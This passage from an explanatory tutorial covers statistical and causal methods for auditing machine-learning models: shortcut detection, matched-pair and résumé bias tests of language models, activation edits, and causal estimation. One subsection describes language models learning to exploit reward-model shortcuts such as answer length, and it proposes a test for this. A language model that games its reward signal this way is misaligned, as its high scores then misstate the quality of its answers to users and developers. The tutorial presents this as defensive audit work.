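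If the estimates in step 2 are right, a rejection means that the feature carries extra information about the outcome. It does not show that the deployed model uses this information, or that the feature causes the outcome. The test would also reject if there were an unrecorded confounder or if the outcome affected the feature. Errors in step 2 can cause false alarms. For example, if the auditor wrongly assumed that only 60% of people with unstable income apply at night, the redrawn gap would average about 7 points, and with 100,000 applicants the test would almost always reject.

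Some such assumption is unavoidable. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a conditional independence test for continuous data has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most 5%. This is because an exact income, to enough decimal places, could determine both the hour and the default through a rule too erratic for any sample to reveal. The data would look as if the hour carried extra information, although income accounted for all of it. A test that rarely raises a false alarm in such cases will therefore rarely detect real dependence.

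Practical tests exclude these cases by assumption. The conditional randomization test assumes that the auditor knows, or can estimate well, how the feature depends on the others. Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, assumes that the auditor can accurately predict both the feature X and the outcome Y from the other features Z. It then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated:

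E[(X − E[X | Z]) × (Y − E[Y | Z])]

This is zero if X and Y are conditionally independent, but it can also be zero when they have a curved relation. (Double machine learning, a method for estimating feature effects, also builds on these errors.)

An auditor with many features to test can use knockoffs, which are artificial copies that mimic the features' correlations with one another but carry no extra information about the outcome. Comparing each feature with its copy limits the expected share of false discoveries. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, simple correlation could not distinguish informative features from closely correlated stand-ins. Knockoffs could, and they did so better with larger samples.

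### Finding possible shortcuts before training

Importance scores for single pixels rarely reveal that a model recognises a particular clinic. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that checks the data for such shortcuts before training. The tool, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image.

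The first score, utility, measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. It is based on their mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | A). The second, detectability, measures how well a separate model can recover the attribute from the image, text or table. An attribute that scores highly on both is a possible shortcut.

A detectability test can mislead when the disease affects the image. If older patients have more cancers, a detector trained to predict age might only be picking up signs of cancer. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate detectors for cancerous and benign cases. They do not separate the cases when the image affects the label instead, because grouping by label could then create a false association through Berkson's paradox.

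They tried the tool on a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The detectors could recover the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same shape. The dimensions are probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. To see how much harm such a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial marker to the training images that was about as useful for prediction as the dimensions, then tested models on images where the marker indicated the wrong answer. AUC fell by about 0.2, which is close to a worst case because the marker was perfectly detectable and always misleading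 in the test.

G-AUDIT identifies attributes a model could exploit, but the auditor still has to test whether a particular model uses them. Experts also need to judge the flagged attributes, since a genuine sign of disease would score highly on both measures. The tool can only check recorded attributes. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of G-AUDIT's developers, gives the example of rulers that often appear in a cancer clinic's photographs. G-AUDIT could not detect that shortcut unless the records noted which images contained a ruler.

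*ShortKit-ML* reports that three of 12 detection methods flagged a shortcut in synthetic data that contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms.

### From "the model uses it" to "it causes the outcome"

An auditor who applies these methods to the hour-only model will correctly find that it relies on the hour. Shuffling the hour lowers the model's AUC from 0.61 to 0.5. The prediction for a night applicant is 5.25 percentage points above the average, and Shapley values attribute all of that difference to the hour. These results do not imply that applying at night causes default.

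Partial dependence is especially easy to mistake for a causal effect because its formula can match the one for an intervention. For the hour-only model, the curve rises from 7.5% by day to 16.25% at night. For an accurate model that also takes income as an input, the curve is flat at 11%, the rate that would result if the lender moved everyone to the same hour. Both curves describe their models correctly. The second also gives the right causal answer, but only because income is the sole confounder and the model accounts for it properly, which an auditor cannot learn from either curve.

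## Changing inputs or internal states and measuring the response

Importance scores help an auditor find inputs that a model might depend on. To test whether it depends on a particular input, the auditor can change only that input and see whether the output changes. The auditor can also do this inside a neural network by editing its internal activity. Like Shapley values, these experiments measure how much the model relies on a feature, not how much the feature affects the real-world outcome.

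### The matched-pair test

A matched-pair test runs the model on two inputs that differ only in the suspected feature. Suppose the lender replaces its hour-only model with one that uses 20 features, and the auditor suspects that the new model still penalises late-night applications. The auditor runs each of 400 real applications through the model twice, once with the hour set to 2pm and once with it set to 2am.

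| | Approved at 2am | Refused at 2am |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at 2pm | 224 | 36 |
| Refused at 2pm | 14 | 126 |

The decision changes in 50 pairs. If the hour favoured neither side overall, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that, where b is the number of pairs approved only at 2pm and c is the number approved only at 2am:

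(b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 14)² / 50 = 9.68

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (p = 0.0019).

Matching makes the test much more sensitive. The approval rates are 65% at 2pm and 59.5% at 2am. If those rates came from two separate groups of 400 people, the p-value would be 0.11, because ordinary differences between applicants could explain the gap. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a similar problem in hiring, where the ratio of selection rates between groups was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers switched to paired experiments as a result.

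The auditor should report the size of the effect as well as the p-value, because with 40,000 pairs even a gap of 0.4 percentage points would be statistically significant. Here, moving an application from 2pm to 2am lowers the approval rate by 22/400, or 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 8.9. Detecting a small imbalance takes a large sample. If the changed decisions split 60–40 between the two directions, the auditor would need about 1,550 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance.

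McNemar's test detects only a net shift toward approval or denial. If changing the hour had turned 25 approvals into denials and 25 denials into approvals, the statistic would be zero even though 50 decisions changed. If the model is deterministic, a single changed decision proves that it uses the edited feature. A model can also use the feature without any decision changing, because a score can move without crossing the approval threshold, so the auditor should compare scores too. If changing the hour to 2am raises predicted risk by an average of 0.8 points across 400 applications, and the changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, a paired t-test gives t = 0.8 / (4/√400) = 4, which is strong evidence that the model uses the hour.

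### Control edits and multiple tests

Some models, including many language models, can give different answers to the same input. The auditor can measure this noise by running each input twice, and can also make a control edit that should not affect the decision, such as changing the application reference number. If that edit changes 45 of the 400 decisions, the 50 changes in the hour test are close to what an irrelevant edit produces, and only their 36–14 split still needs explaining.

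An edit that should change the decision, such as halving the applicant's income, is also a useful check on the test itself. If the decision stays the same, the test may be broken. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) criticizes résumé audits for rarely confirming that their methods could detect bias at all.

Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if the model uses none of the features. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025 here. The hour feature meets this threshold under McNemar's test (p = 0.0019) but narrowly misses it under an exact binomial test on the same 50 changes (p = 0.0026). This is a good reason to name the test in the written plan.

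Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, who swapped names in hiring, lending and medical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the names did.

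### Paired résumés

Economists have long sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models. They used 6,006 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, so every model judged 24,024 pairs. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model had to say whether to offer a phone interview, answering only yes or no.

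GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This is a net gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, although the model made the same decision for both candidates in 94% of pairs. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, but two of these results were not significant after a Bonferroni correction. The four pairs that share each job advertisement are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole advertisements, which did not change the conclusions.

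They attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models to behave, but they did not test this explanation, and their comparison includes only one model from the older generation. The result covers one yes-or-no question with the models' randomness turned off, so an employer would need to repeat the test with its own prompt.

In another design, the model chooses between two candidates. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that a stronger CV would help both names equally. An auditor using this design should also swap the order of the CVs, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

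In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. The versions differed in more than the name, but the work history, education and skills stayed the same. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the men's versions received higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average.

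But the men's and women's versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. To separate these cues, Keita and colleagues gave 300 résumés identical descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The man's details raised the estimate in three of the four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one for the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role.

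An employer could not have used the original comparison to decide whether to hide names or rewrite descriptions. Its result is also hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that ten of the 12 newer models favoured women for interviews. The two audits used different models, cues and questions, so neither result reliably predicts what a model will do in another hiring task.

Keita and colleagues also tested whether the models identified the ethnicity that each cue was meant to signal. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. A null result for a group is weak evidence that ethnicity has no effect if the model did not identify the cue.

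### Removing a pattern from text

In a table of loan applications, the auditor can change a cell. Text is harder to edit, because removing a pattern usually means rewriting a sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this process in *UNMASK* and tested it on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

A separate language model suggested patterns that might reveal the answer, such as a negative word in the second sentence, and wrote each as a rule a computer could check. Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten patterns that were reliably associated with an answer in the training data. They then looked in two steps for signs that the trained models used these patterns.

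The first step was a two-proportion test on existing sentences. If the model wrongly labels 30% of 300 non-contradictory sentence pairs with a negative word as contradictions, but only 20% of 600 comparable pairs without one, the difference has a z-score of 3.3 and is very unlikely to be chance. However, sentences with negative words may be harder for other reasons.

The second step was therefore to remove the pattern. One language model rewrote the text, the rule confirmed that the pattern had gone, and another language model checked that the correct answer had not changed. A paired t-test then compared the predicted probabilities before and after the edit. These are four of the ten results:

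| Pattern and associated answer | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall in probability after editing | Used by BERT? | Used by RoBERTa? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (follows) | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negative word in second sentence (contradicts) | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" (contradicts) | 5.4 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
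| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" (contradicts) | 10.0 | 7.4 points | No | No |

(An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of that answer are ten times as high when the pattern is present.)

All ten patterns passed the two-proportion test in both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. An auditor using only the two-proportion test would therefore have overstated how many patterns the models used. Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong association does not guarantee reliance, but the example they treat as proof is weak. The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed the edit test in both models, yet removing it lowered the probability by about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. It appeared in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

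They also tested models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, where they expected to find no shortcuts. The edits confirmed none of the five testable patterns in one dataset and none of the eight in another. The patterns were words such as "stupid" and "excellent", and the edits had to preserve the review's opinion. The result therefore shows that the models do not depend on particular words, but it does not show that they ignore emotional language altogether.

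In a manual check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct answer. When a text contained several patterns, the rewriting removed them together by default, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper limit on that pattern's own contribution.

### Adding information that should not matter

An auditor can also add something irrelevant. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, inserted useless conditions into 500 mathematics problems. One problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds "given that a = 7 and b = −5", although neither letter appears anywhere else. They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

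(accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered problems) / accuracy on originals

A small language model with three billion parameters had a relative drop in accuracy of 39% on the altered problems. A model with that drop that solved 50% of the originals would solve 30.5% of the altered versions. After 2,000 steps of further training that rewarded correct final answers, the drop shrank to around 17%. Fu and colleagues link this improvement to more causal reasoning, but the correlation between their two measures was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.065). The model is also far weaker than today's leading systems.

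A drop in accuracy here could mean that the model uses every number in its input, or that any extra text makes it less accurate. A control version whose added text is equally long but contains no numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

### Edits that produce unrealistic inputs

Like shuffling, editing can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. The drug-discovery audit in *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It examined three models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. Binding usually happens in a small pocket of the protein, so a model that has learned the mechanism should respond more to changes in the pocket than to changes elsewhere.

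For each drug–protein pair, the researchers edited some of the protein's building blocks (its amino acids) inside the pocket, then the same number outside it. They took the median change in the model's output from each kind of edit and calculated

Score = |median change inside| / (|median change inside| + |median change outside|)

A score of 0.5 means the two medians are the same size. The researchers made the edits by either masking an amino acid with a placeholder or replacing it with a chemically similar one.

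| Model | AUC | Score with masking | Score with replacement | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.402 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.427 | 0.448 | 0.441 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.440 | 0.586 | 0.521 |

The models had similar AUCs but responded differently to the edits, and the model with the highest AUC did not have the highest score. Tarantino and colleagues emphasise that the models rank in the same order under both kinds of edit. But TAPB responded more to changes inside the pocket when the edited protein was chemically plausible, and more to changes outside it when the protein contained placeholders. An auditor who used only masking would have concluded that none of the models favoured the pocket.

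The control edits were not perfectly matched either, because edits inside the pocket were close together while those outside were scattered along the protein. A model might be more sensitive to scattered edits wherever they occur. The score also uses the median of positive and negative changes, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The score can therefore be low even if the model relies on the pocket.

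For tabular data, the auditor can reduce the problem by discarding edited cases that have no close match among real ones.

### Features that affect other features

Sometimes changing one feature would naturally change others. In dim light, a camera may use a longer exposure and a more sensitive setting, so the photograph is blurred and grainy as well as dark. Darkening a daytime photograph with software changes only its brightness, so this test measures the direct effect of brightness on the model's output. The total effect of dim light also includes the effects of blur and grain.

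At the WACV computer-vision conference in 2026, Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, presented a way to estimate total effects. The auditor draws a causal diagram of the imaging process and estimates the average causal effect of a factor V on the model's accuracy M:

E[M | do(V = v₁)] − E[M | do(V = v₀)]

Setting V to a chosen value also changes whatever depends on V in the diagram. The auditor can estimate these changes from existing photographs with recorded camera settings by adjusting for confounders.

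To check the method, the researchers simulated ten imaging processes, each with five interacting distortions, and used each to produce 50,000 altered photographs. Because they controlled the simulation, they could compare the estimates with the true effects. The average error was under one percentage point for all three models. Adding or removing up to four arrows in the diagram increased the average error by less than half a point.

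The usual approach of testing one distortion at a time gave very different results from the simulated processes. A mild dose of impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels across an image, lowered one model's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only distortion. In two of the simulated processes, where images often had other faults too, the same noise lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 12.4 points. In another experiment, two models that locate objects had almost equal scores (57.8 and 57.5), but changing the lighting changed one score by 12.7 points and the other by 3.1.

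Drenkow and colleagues used simulated images because public image collections rarely include enough camera settings. An auditor working with real photographs would not know the true effects and would have to justify the causal diagram.

The distinction between direct and total effects is more contentious for race. Suppose a hiring model ignores names but gives ten points for an internship, which 60% of applicants from one group and 30% from another have done. Swapping names doesn't change any applicant's score, so the direct effect is zero. But the first group still scores three points higher on average. If group membership affects who gets an internship, and there is no confounding, those three points are the total effect.

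A matched-pair test that keeps work history the same is good evidence about whether the model treats otherwise identical applications differently based on the applicant's group. It does not show whether people in one group would have scored better if they had belonged to another, because their education and work history might also have been different. Estimating that effect requires causal assumptions about people's lives as well as access to the model.

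Keita and colleagues point out that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race. Using many names from each group prevents one unusual name from driving the result, but it does not remove an overall difference in social class between the groups' names.

### Reading internal activity and changing it

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, and an auditor can edit those too. Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's written reasoning with random reasoning and used McNemar's test to check whether its accuracy changed. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on three-digit multiplication but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on nine-digit addition, so the written steps affected the answer in multiplication but apparently not in addition.

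An auditor with access to a neural network's internal calculations can use a probe to test what information they contain. Each input produces thousands of internal numbers, and a probe is a simple model that predicts a concept, such as the hour an application was submitted, from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the numbers contain information about the hour or about something correlated with it.

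A network may not use information that a probe can recover from its internal activity. For example, a lending network might calculate one internal number from income and another from the hour of the application, then base its estimate only on the first. A probe could recover the hour perfectly from the second number, but setting that number to zero would not change any estimate. Testing whether the network uses the information therefore requires an intervention, which means changing the internal activity and measuring the output.

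Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 language model (*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of about 0.72 across eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

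Many of the features tracked the format of the question instead of its content. The researchers screened out those that depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, the letter of the correct answer or the topic. After further selection, they kept 55 features and edited them one at a time with the formula

r′ = r + (τ − a)d

Here r is the network's activity at one point in the text, a is the feature's current strength, τ is the strength the researchers want, and d is the direction in which the feature changes the activity. To switch off a feature with a strength of 3, they would subtract 3d from r.

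The edits had small effects, though larger than those of random edits. When the researchers edited activity at the question or the answer options, the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer changed by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen features. The edits corrected 0.189% of answers that had been wrong, while random edits corrected 0.058%. But across 41,280 edited runs, they corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct ones wrong, so the edits influenced the model's answers without making it more accurate overall.

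Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an existing method for finding features linked to errors. The features it found predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, barely better than random features (0.761), and 95.5% of them failed the screen for format and topic. Editing them moved the score gap much further than editing the 55 selected features at the same position, but corrected errors no more reliably. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the output even if it has little to do with why the answer is wrong.

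Internal edits have the same weaknesses as edits to inputs. They may push the network into a state that never occurs naturally, and the random edits in this experiment were not exactly matched in size. After the researchers adjusted for size and context, editing the selected features still had a larger effect than random edits at the answer options, but no longer at the question. A null result is also hard to interpret, because a network may store the same information in several places and keep using the copies that were not edited.

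### Shortcuts in reward models

Shortcuts can spread from one model to another during training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, which has learned to imitate people's preferences. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores regardless of quality, the language model will learn to write long answers.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, examined reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three datasets of paired preferred and rejected answers. On new examples from the same dataset, the models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on average. Removing the images from these test examples lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points, so the models could usually pick the preferred answer without seeing the image.

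On examples from the other datasets, average accuracy fell to 68.1% even with the images. To investigate why, the researchers trained a second set of reward models on text alone. When these text-only models got a new example right, the original models were 39.5 points more accurate than when the text-only models got it wrong. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to text shortcuts, though the examples the text-only models got wrong may also have been harder in other ways. The image-removal result is better evidence of reliance because it compares the same examples with and without the image.

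Most of the shortcut did not depend on answer length. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of examples in one dataset but only 31.5% in another, so always choosing the longer answer would work well on the first and badly on the second. But when the researchers balanced the test examples by length, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. In one dataset, the rejected answers were correct answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often added irrelevant details that made these answers easy to identify. The model trained on this dataset scored 100% on new examples of the same kind but as low as 47.8% on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

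Ravuru and Srivastava found similar patterns in RewardBench 2, a public collection of preferred and rejected answers. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. Elsewhere in the collection, length and formatting were associated with people's choices. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns.

To test whether a reward model favors longer answers, an auditor can take several hundred answers, pad each with sentences that add nothing, and compare each answer's score before and after padding. A good reward model should give the padded version the same score or a lower one. If the scores rise, the auditor should repeat the test with different kinds of padding, in case the model is responding to a polite phrase or a summary rather than to length.

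## Estimating from existing records whether a feature causes the outcome

The auditor has to study borrowers to learn whether applying at night makes them default, because editing the hour in the lender's software cannot show this. The most direct test would be to change the feature at random in people's lives, but nobody can randomly assign job losses, and most audits start from records of what people chose to do. The auditor can estimate a feature's effect from those records if they add assumptions about how the records arose.

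The auditor first draws a causal diagram, uses it to choose which variables to adjust for, and checks that the records contain comparable people with and without the feature. The auditor then calculates the estimate and tries to refute it.

### From a diagram to an estimate

The diagram should show everything that might affect both the feature and the outcome, including things nobody recorded. The lender's diagram has arrows from income stability to both the hour of application and default. It also has an arrow from the hour to default, because the auditor wants to know whether that effect exists and how strong it is.

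Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who share the same value of it. Pearl's back-door rule determines which variables to adjust for. A back-door path is a route between the feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature, such as hour ← income → default. These paths create associations that the feature did not cause. The chosen variables must block every back-door path and must not include anything the feature affects.

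Adjusting for a variable on a path usually blocks the path. The exception is a collider, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) defines as a variable with both neighboring arrows on the path pointing into it (→ collider ←). A collider blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it or for something it affects. Income is the only variable on the lender's back-door path and is not a collider, so adjusting for income is enough.

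The auditor then checks for overlap, meaning that each income group includes people who applied by day and people who applied at night. Here, 100 of the 400 applicants with unstable income applied by day, and 100 of the 600 with stable income applied at night, so both groups allow a comparison. If everyone with unstable income had applied at night, the auditor could not tell from the records how such people fare after applying by day. When there are many variables, auditors estimate each person's probability of having the feature, called the propensity score, and drop cases whose scores are close to 0 or 1. The result then applies only to the remaining cases.

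Within each income group, night and day applicants default at the same rate. Standardisation averages the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of all applicants. As in the earlier calculation, this gives 11% for both night and day applications, so the estimated effect is zero. But with only 1,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4.6 to +4.6 percentage points, so the auditor cannot rule out a moderate effect.

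Reading this estimate as causal requires several assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same values of the adjustment variables Z, the feature is unrelated to the outcomes they would have with or without it. In symbols, Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ X | Z.
- **Overlap:** 0 < P(X = 1 | Z) < 1 for every kind of person in the comparison.
- **No interference:** one person's application hour does not affect whether another person defaults.
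- **A well-defined change:** applying at night has the same effect however it comes about.

The records must also be accurate. If the lender had recorded the wrong income group for a random 10% of people, the standardised default rates would be 13.3% for night and 9.2% for day, leaving about four points of the original 8.75-point gap. The same adjustment removes the whole gap when the records are perfect.

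### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which the feature affects the outcome, is a mistake. Suppose the feature in the lending table were "lost a job in the past year" instead of "applied at night", with every number unchanged. Job loss makes income unstable, and unstable income leads to default. If no other variable confounds the comparison, losing a job raises the default rate by 8.75 points. Adjusting for income would reduce the estimate to zero, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that job loss has no effect. The same figures therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether income affects the feature or the feature affects income.

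Adjusting for a common effect of the feature and the outcome can create an association between them where there was none. For example, a lender has 1,000 night applicants and 1,000 day applicants, and 10% of each group default. The lender later phones every defaulter, half of the night applicants who keep paying, and a tenth of the day applicants who do. Among the people it phones, 18% of night applicants and 53% of day applicants have defaulted. Standardising over whether applicants were phoned gives default rates of 6.7% for night and 19.5% for day, so applying at night would seem to lower the risk of default.

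Researchers have made this mistake with real data. *Regression and Causality* lists the birthweight paradox as an example. Low-birthweight babies of smokers die less often than low-birthweight babies of non-smokers, probably because when a non-smoker's baby is small, the cause is more likely to be something more dangerous than smoking, such as a birth defect.

A variable recorded before the feature is not always safe to adjust for. For instance, shift work might lead people to apply at night and take more sick days, while poor health might lead to sick days and missed payments. Sick days are then a collider, and adjusting for them links the hour to default through shift work and health. Also adjusting for shift work or health would remove this link, as *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains for a diagram of this shape.

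Statisticians disagree about how much this bias matters. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) contrasts Pearl's warnings with Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin's advice to adjust for anything that describes people before treatment. It cites simulations in which the bias was small in many realistic settings. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting only for earlier variables that directly or indirectly affect the feature, the outcome or both. This is a sensible default because leaving out a confounder often does more harm than adjusting for a variable that introduces bias.

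### If nobody recorded income

Without income on file, the auditor has only the crude default rates of 16.25% and 7.5%, a risk ratio (RR) of 2.17. The E-value expresses how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away the whole ratio:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.17 + √(2.17 × 1.17) = 3.76

A confounder could account for the entire association if it were linked to both the hour and default by risk ratios of 3.76. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. (For ratios below 1, the auditor inverts the ratio first. For odds ratios when at least 15% of people have the outcome, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root first.)

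Income is strong enough. Unstable income is 4.5 times as common among night applicants as among day applicants (75% against 16.7%), and it multiplies the risk of default by four. The largest risk ratio that a confounder with links of strength a and b can produce by itself is

a × b / (a + b − 1) = 4.5 × 4 / 7.5 = 2.4

This exceeds 2.17, so income could explain the whole association, and in this example it does.

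By published standards, an E-value of 3.76 would look reassuring. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) reports one of 1.40 for a death rate 8.9% higher at 9 micrograms of air pollution per cubic metre than at 5. The survey *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* collected 516 E-values from 87 papers. Where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results, the median was 1.82, according to Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*

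*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) sets no cut-off for a large E-value. It advises naming the likely confounders, comparing the E-value with the strength of measured variables, and calculating a second E-value for the confidence limit nearest to no effect. With 1,000 applicants, the interval for the lender's ratio runs from 1.51 to 3.10, so the second E-value is 2.40.

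Critics object that the E-value only transforms the risk ratio and contains no information about actual confounders. Some fear that it makes researchers complacent, because many weak confounders could together be very strong. Others fear that it causes needless alarm, because adjusting for variables such as age and sex also removes part of the influence of unmeasured ones.

Sjölander and Greenland show that both criticisms can be right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study anti-inflammatory painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses, treating 14 measured variables as the only confounders. Without adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24 and its E-value was 1.79. The 14 variables' combined links with painkiller use (9.9) and diagnosis (261) were far above the E-value, yet adjusting for all of them lowered the risk ratio only to 1.15. The links were so large because they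 came from comparing extreme combinations of characteristics that very few patients had.

They still consider the E-value useful when the concern is a single known confounder, as it is for the lender. An auditor who suspects that income is the confounder should collect payslips from a sample of applicants and measure income's links to the feature and the outcome directly.

### Double machine learning

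When there are too many confounders to match applicants on all of them, double machine learning uses prediction instead:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from the confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and measure how the leftover part of the outcome changes with the leftover part of the feature.

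If x̃ and ỹ are the leftovers, the estimated effect is Σ x̃ỹ / Σ x̃². The predictions for each case come from models trained on other cases, so that overfitting doesn't distort the leftovers. Small errors in the two models have a limited effect on the estimate because they are multiplied together. The product of the errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases (Fokoué, 2026, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*).

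In the lending table, someone with unstable income has a 75% chance of applying at night and a 20% chance of default. If that person applies at night and defaults, the leftovers are 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each applicant's two leftovers are multiplied together, and these products add up to zero over all 1,000 applicants, so the estimate is zero. If income is left out, both predictions are just the overall averages, and the method gives the crude gap of 8.75 points, with a p-value below 0.0001.

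The documentation for SHAP, a popular program for calculating Shapley values, demonstrates the method on a simulated software company. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues trained a model to predict which of 10,000 customers would renew their subscriptions. The model associated higher advertising spending with more renewals, although advertising had no effect in the simulation. The company spent more on customers who used the product heavily or had a recent upgrade, and both made renewal more likely. Double machine learning adjusted for these variables and correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

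Double machine learning got the effect of discounts wrong. In the simulation, discounts slightly increase renewals, but sales staff give the largest ones to customers who seem to need the product least. The records don't include how much customers need the product, so the method estimated a large negative effect even after adjusting for everything on file. A company that trusted this estimate would cut its discounts and lose customers.

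Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal, so adjusting for interactions removes part of the calls' effect. Dillon and colleagues suggest that when an auditor can't tell a confounder from a mediator, adjusting is generally safer, because failing to adjust tends to produce false effects. This advice does not apply to colliders such as the lender's follow-up calls, because adjusting for a collider creates a false effect.

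### How such estimates compare with experiments

Researchers can test these methods by comparing their estimates with the results of experiments that have already measured the same effect. How closely the two match varies widely, and seems to depend mainly on whether the records include the factors that determined who got the treatment.

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates from double machine learning with the results of 37 randomised trials of US job-training and employment programmes. The method used tax records to predict what participants would have earned without the programme. Across the trials, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical error of the machine-learning estimates was $2,073 a year, slightly below the $2,126 that sampling error alone produced in the trials. Double machine learning had a typical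 bias of $1,717, compared with $3,960 and $4,485 for two older statistical methods. The improvement depended on detailed work histories and on models flexible enough to use them.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared estimates from double machine learning with the results of 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. Even with over 5,000 features per user, the method badly overestimated the adverts' effects. For outcomes such as page views, the median increase was 29% in the experiments, but the method estimated 83%. For purchases, it was 5% in the experiments, against an estimate of 24%. Facebook chooses who sees an advert through rapid auctions, and the researchers had no record of the details that decided the auctions.

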